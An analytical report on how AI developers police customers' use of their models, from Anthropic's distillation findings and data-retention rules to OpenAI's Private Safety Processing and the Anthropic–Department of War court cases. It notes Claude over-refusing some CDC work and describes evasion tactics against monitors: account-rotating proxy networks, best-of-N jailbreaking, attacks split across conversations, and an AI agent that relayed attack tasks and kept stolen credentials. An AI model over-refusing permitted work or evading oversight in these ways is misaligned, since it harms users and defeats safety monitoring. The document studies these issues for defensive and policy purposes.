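OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that progress by the two companies' technical teams made the deal possible. Neither company has published the details. The protections may address OpenAI's original concern, for example by making it harder for SpaceX to train Grok on GPT-6's answers. Or they may be minor changes that let OpenAI drop a threat that would have been expensive to carry out. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the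 revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just bought and perhaps to rent OpenAI space in its data centres.

If OpenAI did get real concessions, then a developer's threat can work without being carried out. If it didn't, that was probably because losing Cursor would have hurt OpenAI too. Rohrer had no such leverage. Losing his business would have made no noticeable difference to OpenAI's revenue, so OpenAI could insist on its terms.

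The new agreement also doesn't restrict the rest of the editor. Grok Build says it will keep "supporting a variety of third-party models", in a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). If GPT-6 refuses a request, a programmer can send it to another company's model without leaving the editor. Whether that model also refuses depends on its own developer's rules.

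### Customers who hide who they are

OpenAI knew who Rohrer, Latitude and SpaceX were, but a ban is much harder to enforce against someone who signs up under false names from a country where the developer has little chance of using the courts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, then training their own models on the answers to copy Claude's abilities. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected because the companies had used Claude without permission, in violation of its terms and its ban on access from China.

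| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, and rewriting politically sensitive questions to avoid censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

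Anthropic says the companies bought access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. The networks also spread their traffic between Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds.

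Limits on individual accounts do little against such a network. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. At 50 requests a minute, the cap on Anthropic's lowest API tier in May 2026, one account would need about 222 days to send 16 million requests, while 24,000 accounts each sending at that rate would need less than 15 minutes.

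Anthropic couldn't identify the networks from the content of individual requests either. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A real analyst might write the same thing. The prompt looked suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic built classifiers to detect patterns across accounts and tools to identify accounts acting together. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts had similar traffic, coordinated timing and shared payment methods.

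Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, using IP addresses, other data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It did not publish the data, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had publicly responded when its article appeared.

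If Anthropic's account is correct, its regional ban made access slower and more expensive for these companies but did not keep them out. They had to pay resellers, manage thousands of accounts and risk losing them, but MiniMax still completed over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

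Better identity checks would make each replacement account more expensive. Anthropic also shares technical information about these networks with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, so that a network banned by one company has more trouble using another. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. This could matter most against customers Anthropic can't identify, because they keep the answers they have already received even after their accounts are closed.

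## What changes when a partner's cloud serves the model?

The proxy networks that Anthropic uncovered in early 2026 sent some of their requests to Claude through other companies' clouds. Anthropic has less information about customers on those clouds and needs the cloud company's help to cut off a customer's access.

Amazon sells access to Claude through a service called Bedrock, Google through its Agent Platform and Microsoft through Foundry. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can add Claude to its account. The bank pays AWS, and its lawyers and security staff don't have to vet a new supplier.

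When the bank's software sends a prompt to Claude on Bedrock, AWS checks the bank's credentials, runs the model and returns the answer. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, prompts and answers for every Claude model before Fable 5 stayed inside AWS, and Anthropic never saw them. Any classifier that checked them therefore had to run inside AWS, and Anthropic needed AWS to install any better classifier it trained. If a classifier flagged a conversation, nobody at Anthropic could read it to see whether the flag was right.

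Anthropic therefore had rules for customers whose behaviour it couldn't observe. AWS was in a better position to observe them, but it has other interests. It sells models from several developers with different rules, and a customer that breaks Anthropic's rules may spend far more on AWS's storage and computing than on Claude.

### The 30-day rule

Anthropic changed this arrangement for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses could use them only if they allowed prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, whichever company's cloud they used.

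Anthropic calls the models under this rule Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes them as substantially more capable than earlier models and more dangerous if misused. The six Covered Models as of November 9 were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic decides which models are covered, and the rule then applies on every platform that offers them. Other Claude models keep their old terms.

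AWS implemented the rule through a setting called provider_data_share, the only one Bedrock accepted for the two new models. AWS warned customers that, once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary." According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, however, data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS and data retained through Google's Agent Platform stays in Google Cloud. The companies may have changed the arrangement after the launch. For Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic explains how to turn retention on but makes no similar promise about where the data stays.

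By default, no Anthropic employee could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one in certain cases, such as after an automated system flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

These limits didn't solve the problem for many regulated businesses. A hospital that uses AWS has already signed a contract with AWS that American health privacy law requires for companies handling patient data. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ asked whether hospitals would now need another such contract with Anthropic. A German user called the change a "deal breaker". Companies also had to add Anthropic to the list of suppliers that handle their customers' data and review their legal grounds for sharing it. A few Reddit comments aren't enough to tell how many customers left.

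Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that AWS had given up its main advantage as a neutral party between customers and developers. He also warned European companies about the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. This objection is weaker because AWS is also American, so the law already applied to it. Sharing data with Anthropic only adds another company that could receive a demand.

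Farris also criticised how AWS introduced the setting. AWS released it at the same time as the models, without notifying customers' security teams in advance. AWS provided a way to block data sharing across a whole organisation, but mentioned it only in a subsection of its documentation. Changes to the setting appeared in the logs under a different label from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms could miss them. An employee who wanted to try Fable 5 might have agreed to share data before the company's security team knew this was possible.

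### Why an attack can escape checks on single requests

Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks look harmless one request at a time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation. In a later one, the same person asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

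Some simple arithmetic shows why combining them helps. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is planning a break-in, and that attackers are five times as likely as other users to ask each of six questions about a company's defences. One of these questions raises the chance that the user is an attacker from 0.01% to about 0.05%. But if one user asks all six, and each question is independent evidence, the odds multiply:

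odds of an attack = (1 / 9,999) × 5⁶ ≈ 1.56

These odds correspond to a probability of about 61%. The real figure would be lower because the questions aren't independent. A professional hired to test the company's defences would probably ask all six as well. Even so, 61% might be enough to justify a closer look, whereas a system that doesn't retain questions after answering them never reaches a probability above 0.05%.

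Anthropic also gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer might catch this without keeping any text, by counting how many of an account's requests the classifier blocks. The count wouldn't help the developer detect the break-in, because none of those six questions would trigger a block.

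Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. If a criminal steals a bank's key to Claude, each request comes from a legitimate customer's account and may look ordinary. The theft shows only when someone compares the traffic with the bank's usual requests. Attackers' own software can also carry information from one session to the next. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with other software) gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

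There is a good case for monitoring across requests, but it doesn't settle who should hold the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how much of the original text a developer needs in addition to the signals that software extracts from it.

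### Two systems for monitoring customers' data

Anthropic expected to lose business over the 30-day rule. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and that the risk to its business would be greater if competitors did not follow. About a week later, on August 19, OpenAI announced that it would not follow Anthropic's rule.

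OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related conversations without letting OpenAI's employees read them. It is for eligible businesses and API customers, not people with ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

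On September 1, Anthropic announced its own alternative. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets businesses keep the 30 days of conversations in their own cloud accounts. More than 100 customers helped design it, including several of the largest American banks. Such customers have much more bargaining power than a small company that builds one app on Claude.

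In a larger concession, Anthropic also agreed to let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Less than a month earlier, it had called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic limited the exception to customers' internal business applications, which reduces the risk because strangers don't use those. But an employee or someone with stolen credentials could still split an attack across conversations, and nobody would have the stored text needed to connect the conversations.

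Anthropic released an early version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on November 23. The interim exception, which now includes Fable 5.2, continues for a limited time while customers move to the new system. The table compares this system with OpenAI's.

| Step | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's own cloud account | Infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted storage at OpenAI |
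| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | Prompts and answers from a rolling period | Prompts and answers from related conversations |
| What the customer receives | An alert with details of the problem | A full alert |
| What the developer receives | An alert without the conversations | The category and severity of the problem |
| Who can act | The customer decides how to respond to its alert | OpenAI can decide to enforce its rules, and the customer can investigate and appeal |

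Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic will get an alert as well as the customer, though its September announcement emphasised that alerts would go directly to customers. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic won't be able to open the conversations behind the alert. Anthropic's system is therefore more like OpenAI's than the companies' announcements suggest. OpenAI says it may use its signal to decide whether to act against a customer. Turow described how the customer can respond, but it is unclear what Anthropic will do with its own alert.

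Businesses choose which parts of Anthropic's system they want. They can store the conversations themselves, control the encryption keys, or replace review by Anthropic's employees with fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for these options, but businesses that store the conversations pay their cloud company for the storage.

Checks on individual requests continue under both systems. Under the interim exception, Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. If a bank asks Fable 5 to write an attack program, the cybersecurity classifier can still block the request even though nobody keeps a copy of it. Anthropic can also withdraw the exception if a customer misuses it.

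OpenAI makes one exception to its promise not to keep customers' content. American law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its software flags as possible cases and has people review them. It does this even for customers with zero data retention.

### How software can read text that employees can't

A classifier needs the plain text of a conversation to classify it, so a program has to decrypt any encrypted text first. When Anthropic or OpenAI promises that it can't see a customer's data, it means that employees can't open the text, though a program still can.

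On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs Anthropic's monitoring software, and the data stays in that company's environment. Turow described occasional 15-minute scans of the stored conversations. The customer holds the keys, so it presumably has to let the scanning software use them while refusing access to everyone at Anthropic and the cloud company. The customer can also record each access in its own audit log. If a customer withdrew the keys, the software could not read the conversations, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to keep supplying the model.

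Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic did not disclose how long a period the software examines at once. The length matters because attackers can wait between steps. If the software looks only at stored conversations and the customer deletes them after 30 days, it cannot connect steps taken 31 days apart. Keeping a short record of earlier warnings would help only if the first step had triggered one.

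OpenAI has published less about how its software reads the text. It promised a technical white paper for September, when it also planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing. The rollout began that month, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). But neither that article nor *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) cites the white paper in its late-November description of the product.

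In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a conference talk, the OpenAI engineer Tetali lists three techniques that could work together: encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation. The summary covers safety systems for cloud models in general, so it doesn't establish that Private Safety Processing uses all three.

1. The customer encrypts its conversations and keeps the key.
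2. A processor sets aside a protected part of its memory, which even the owner of the machine can't read. This is confidential computing.
3. The processor produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. This is remote attestation.
4. The customer's system checks the statement and releases the key only if it approves of the program.
5. The program decrypts the conversations inside the protected memory, looks for patterns and sends out a category and a severity.

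The last step reveals very little if the program does only what the developer says it does. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, for example, each alert would be one of only 100 possible messages. But whoever writes the program decides what triggers an alert. A developer that could change the program without the customer noticing could make it report every conversation that mentioned a planned merger, and the alert alone would then reveal a valuable secret. The customer therefore needs to know which program is running as well as who holds the key.

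This makes updates difficult. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier within months of releasing Fable 5, and any developer will want to respond quickly to new attacks. But customers have to approve each new version as a different program. Inspecting every update gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw it was meant to fix, while approving updates automatically means trusting the developer again. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and what to do during an incident.

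OpenAI is also testing Private Inference in a limited trial that began on November 25. The system would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model is processing them. Any classifier that read this traffic would presumably have to run inside the same protected environment as the model. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple, Google and Meta already run similar private AI systems, and that users still have to trust the hardware maker, the network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems.

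Gogia thinks systems like OpenAI's are feasible, and that the hard part is verifying what they do. Security companies have worked with signals extracted from private data for decades, so he is plausibly right about feasibility. A customer trying to verify the software can check its own keys and logs, but it can't judge how many attacks the software misses without knowing what the software looks for. If the developer published those details, it would also help attackers evade detection.

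### Who deals with the alerts

Under Anthropic's new system, a bank's security team can receive an alert called a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor answers. The team can look up the conversations in the bank's own storage and decide what to do.

The bank's staff are often better placed to do this review than Anthropic's. They can ask an employee why she wanted to know about remote access, or check whether she was testing the bank's defences. They may also be the only people allowed to read the text, since regulated companies have strict rules about who can see legal advice or unpublished financial information. Many customers told Anthropic they accepted the need for human review but wanted their own staff to do it.

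Customers also have to pay the people who review flagged conversations, and a large bank may need several of them because most flags may be false. Gogia argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. An understaffed company could let the alerts pile up, and Anthropic couldn't tell from its own copy of an alert whether anyone had read the conversation.

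A customer will usually want to stop a thief who is using its credentials or an AI agent that is breaking into its databases. The customer has less reason to cooperate if the misuse is profitable or the person responsible is a senior manager. In the worst case, the customer is deliberately breaking the rules and learns from the alert that the misuse has been detected. Anthropic also receives an alert, which provides some protection in this case if Anthropic acts on it.

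A developer that acts without reading the text may punish innocent customers. OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, so a high severity for "cyberattack" could come from a criminal or from a company testing its own systems. The customer can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations. But a law firm may have no right to share them, and it would then have to accept OpenAI's decision or reveal its clients' secrets.

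Keeping each customer's data separate may also make it harder to find attackers who use many customers' accounts. Anthropic traced a network of accounts to DeepSeek partly through shared payment methods and the timing of requests. On a partner cloud, the cloud company handles the payments. Software that scans one customer's storage can link that customer's conversations to one another, but linking them to another customer's requires comparing information from both. Anthropic could compare the alerts it receives, but this would miss conversations that never triggered an alert.

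Anthropic also gives up a source of training data. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic will not train its models or classifiers on conversations in the new system. If a classifier repeatedly flags a bank's fraud investigators by mistake, Anthropic can't use those conversations to retrain it. Anthropic would need the bank to describe the problem or provide examples that contain no confidential information.

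By late November, Anthropic's system was in public beta on the company's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft Foundry was due to follow.

### Withdrawing a model from a partner's cloud

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US government export control directive. AWS announced the request in an update to its launch post. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models remained available.

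The government issued the directive to Anthropic, Anthropic asked AWS to comply, and AWS cut off customers that had no part in the decision. Because AWS ran the service, Anthropic didn't need to find or contact any of them. Export controls usually restrict who can obtain a technology abroad, but Anthropic's request covered everyone. It isn't clear from InfoQ's account whether the directive required that or whether Anthropic had no quicker way to comply.

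Customers that had agreed to share their data with Anthropic could lose access to the models while the data-sharing setting stayed on. InfoQ advised them to restore the old setting themselves, using a rule that Farris had published.

Fable 5 later returned, and Anthropic's November list has it as generally available on all three partner clouds. The episode shows that a developer can get a model withdrawn from a cloud it doesn't own, at least when the cloud company cooperates and the government is behind the request. Removing one customer for breaking Anthropic's rules is harder in some ways, because Anthropic first has to learn what the customer did, and AWS then has to act against a business that may be one of its largest customers. AWS can withdraw a model or remove a customer because it controls the servers that run the model.

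## What can a developer enforce on a customer's closed network?

On a closed network, the customer controls the servers and the developer can't see into them. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense's current name for itself) has made public unusually detailed evidence about such an arrangement. Anthropic's staff described under oath what they can and can't do once the department has a copy of Claude. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the department could exclude the company for insisting on its rules.

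### What Anthropic can do after delivery

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement, mostly from facts that neither side disputed.

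Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business, swore that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model that the department has deployed. Anthropic can't read the department's prompts either. Its part in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or one of its main contractors. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

A classifier on a closed network can score every prompt without giving its developer any information or control. Claude Gov, for example, includes software that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block anything.

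Anthropic can retrain Claude Gov, but it can't make the department switch to the new version. The department and the cloud companies test each new model before approving it, and the department decides when to deploy it.

The remaining control is the usage policy, and the department's platform partners agreed to a version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed them to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these limits purely contractual. If the department broke them, Anthropic might never find out, and it might have to pursue the partner that had accepted the policy rather than the department.

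Anthropic can still affect what happens on the network through training, because the model keeps its trained refusals wherever it runs. But training is a crude way to enforce a policy. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its work.

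Mass surveillance would be even harder to prevent through training. A request to summarise 500 text messages can look the same whether the senders are Americans or foreign soldiers, and whether or not a judge approved the collection. A model that refused all such requests would be useless for the intelligence work that Anthropic allowed.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

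Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given how much harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the legal gap in surveillance more serious.

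On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

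On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department issued its formal determination on March 3, and its chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

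The department's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Ramasamy's evidence later contradicted this, and the government stopped defending it. But the memo contained two other complaints, both about what a developer does when it can't see how a customer uses its model.

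One claim was that Anthropic wanted to approve military decisions. Michael later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Nobody could run an air defence system that way. But according to the LessWrong essay *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that the company never wanted a role in approving operations. She said it had offered contract language denying itself any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The two accounts may describe the same proposal, which Anthropic could have meant as an offer to consider exceptions and the department could have understood as a requirement to ask permission.

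Michael also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. The complaint concerned a comment that an Anthropic executive had made to one of the department's software suppliers. Anthropic gave the court media reports that identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record before the California court did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

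Anthropic could not look at the traffic on the department's network, as it could have on its own servers. It could only ask someone, and the department treated the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

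OpenAI avoided having to enforce its policies on a closed network by declining to deliver its models to one. The department can use the models for classified work only through a cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates. OpenAI won't install them on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those aboard drones. OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government, and safety researchers with clearances will also be involved.

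| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partner platforms that Anthropic can't reach | Cloud only |
| What the developer can see | No prompts or risk scores | Enough to check its limits, according to OpenAI |
| Safety software | Scores prompts but can't block them | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Permitted uses | Many, with bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | "All lawful purposes", with further limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions |

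OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department stays within the limits. It criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. The criticism is fair in the case of Claude Gov, since Anthropic gave evidence that it had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But OpenAI can verify compliance with a rule only if it can see the relevant facts and the rule is clear enough to apply to them.

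### What OpenAI's classifiers could see

Suppose an analyst uploads two lists of phone numbers and asks the model which numbers appear on both. A classifier can read the lists, but it can't determine from them whether the owners are Americans, how the department got the numbers, or what the analyst will do with the matches. It would be more likely to detect misuse in a request to compile files on 50 named American journalists.

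Weapons pose a similar problem. If a user sends a photograph and asks the model to find the armoured vehicles, the answer may go either to an officer, who decides whether to fire, or to software that fires automatically. The classifier receives the same photograph and answer in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. OpenAI's engineers could ask what the system is for, but they would have to rely on the department's answer. OpenAI hasn't published how many of its staff have this role or what records they can inspect.

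OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, which the agreement doesn't allow. This is partly convincing, because a drone that loses its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre. But a weapon with a working link could, and a model in a data centre could also choose targets in advance for missiles guided by much simpler software. The cloud-only rule makes some autonomous weapons impractical, and OpenAI has to rely on the contract for the others.

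### What the contract lets OpenAI do

The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If nothing requires human control over a weapon, this clause doesn't prohibit the models from directing it independently. The department writes its own policy, so it has considerable influence over which weapons the ban covers.

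OpenAI says the department can't weaken the limits by changing the rules later, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The contract's wording supports this most clearly for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date (January 25, 2023). But the clause on human control gives no date for "Department policy", so the department could argue that the phrase means the policy in force when somebody uses the model.

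On March 2, OpenAI and the department added language that bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys from companies. The clause on purchased data addresses Anthropic's complaint that the law has gaps, since an agency may be able to buy information that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement.

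Anthropic was also worried about accidental surveillance, but the March language covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" monitoring. An investigation of foreigners that incidentally monitored thousands of Americans might not violate it. The original agreement also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, whether intended or not, but the published extract doesn't define how much constraint is enough.

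If a classifier found a violation, OpenAI could block the request, since it says it keeps full discretion over its safety software. It could also end the contract if the department broke the terms. If OpenAI wanted to block a lawful use, the department could cite its right to use the models for all lawful purposes. Outsiders can't tell whether that right or OpenAI's discretion would prevail, because OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract.

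Ending the contract would be a drastic step for OpenAI. It would have to decide, probably from classified evidence, that the department had acted unlawfully or broken another term, while the department denied it. OpenAI would also know that the government had acted against Anthropic after a disagreement about terms.

In an internal memo that the news site The Information claimed to have obtained, Amodei called the safety arrangements between OpenAI and the department "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost its place, and he overstated the case, because OpenAI can stop a request that plainly breaks the rules, which Anthropic couldn't do on the department's network. But OpenAI also overstated its case when it said it was "confident" that its models cannot be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because its published terms and tools don't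 support that much confidence.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims in the San Francisco case.

Lin's main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology when they announced the measures, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't accept this. Anthropic's two bans had applied throughout the department's use of Claude. In that time, the department had given the company an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after an 18-month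 review, a Top Secret facility clearance.

The government's other actions also made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which would make little sense if he thought Claude was dangerous. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations before the order took effect. Anthropic could have explained that it had no remote access to Claude, which would have refuted the department's main technical argument.

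Her third finding was about the statute, Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

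Lin accepted in the ruling that the department could choose another supplier, which Anthropic had never disputed.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The department had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend it while considering the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

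On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion two to one. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to interfere with how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts such as planting malicious code. The majority read "manipulate" more broadly. It took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

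On that reading, ordinary safety training counts as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, called the manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, RedState reported. He added that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority thought training could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic had no access to Claude after deployment, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

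Ramasamy's evidence therefore doesn't refute the majority's argument. Anthropic can't switch Claude off during a battle, but it can decide beforehand what Claude will refuse, and a soldier can't retrain the model when it refuses a request. A cautious buyer might worry more about refusals on a closed network than on a cloud, because nobody at Anthropic could see the problem or quickly correct it.

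There was less evidence that Claude would refuse a military task. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The refusals resemble the CDC incident, which involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. In the California case, the evidence about an operation was one ambiguous comment, followed by Amodei's assurance that the company had no objection. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved.

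The majority found that the department had skipped steps the Act requires before an exclusion, but called the error harmless because those steps would not have changed the decision. It also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 Act required the same malicious intent as Section 3252 and so did not cover Anthropic's openly stated restrictions.

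Both courts can be right about the statutes, which are worded differently. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, although the cases did not cover exactly the same conduct. Lin's case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Those measures reached far beyond the military's own systems and look more like punishment than does the exclusion the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

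On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The company argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

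Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are not many to predict from, but the split vote and the majority's broad reading give the other judges reasons to review the ruling.

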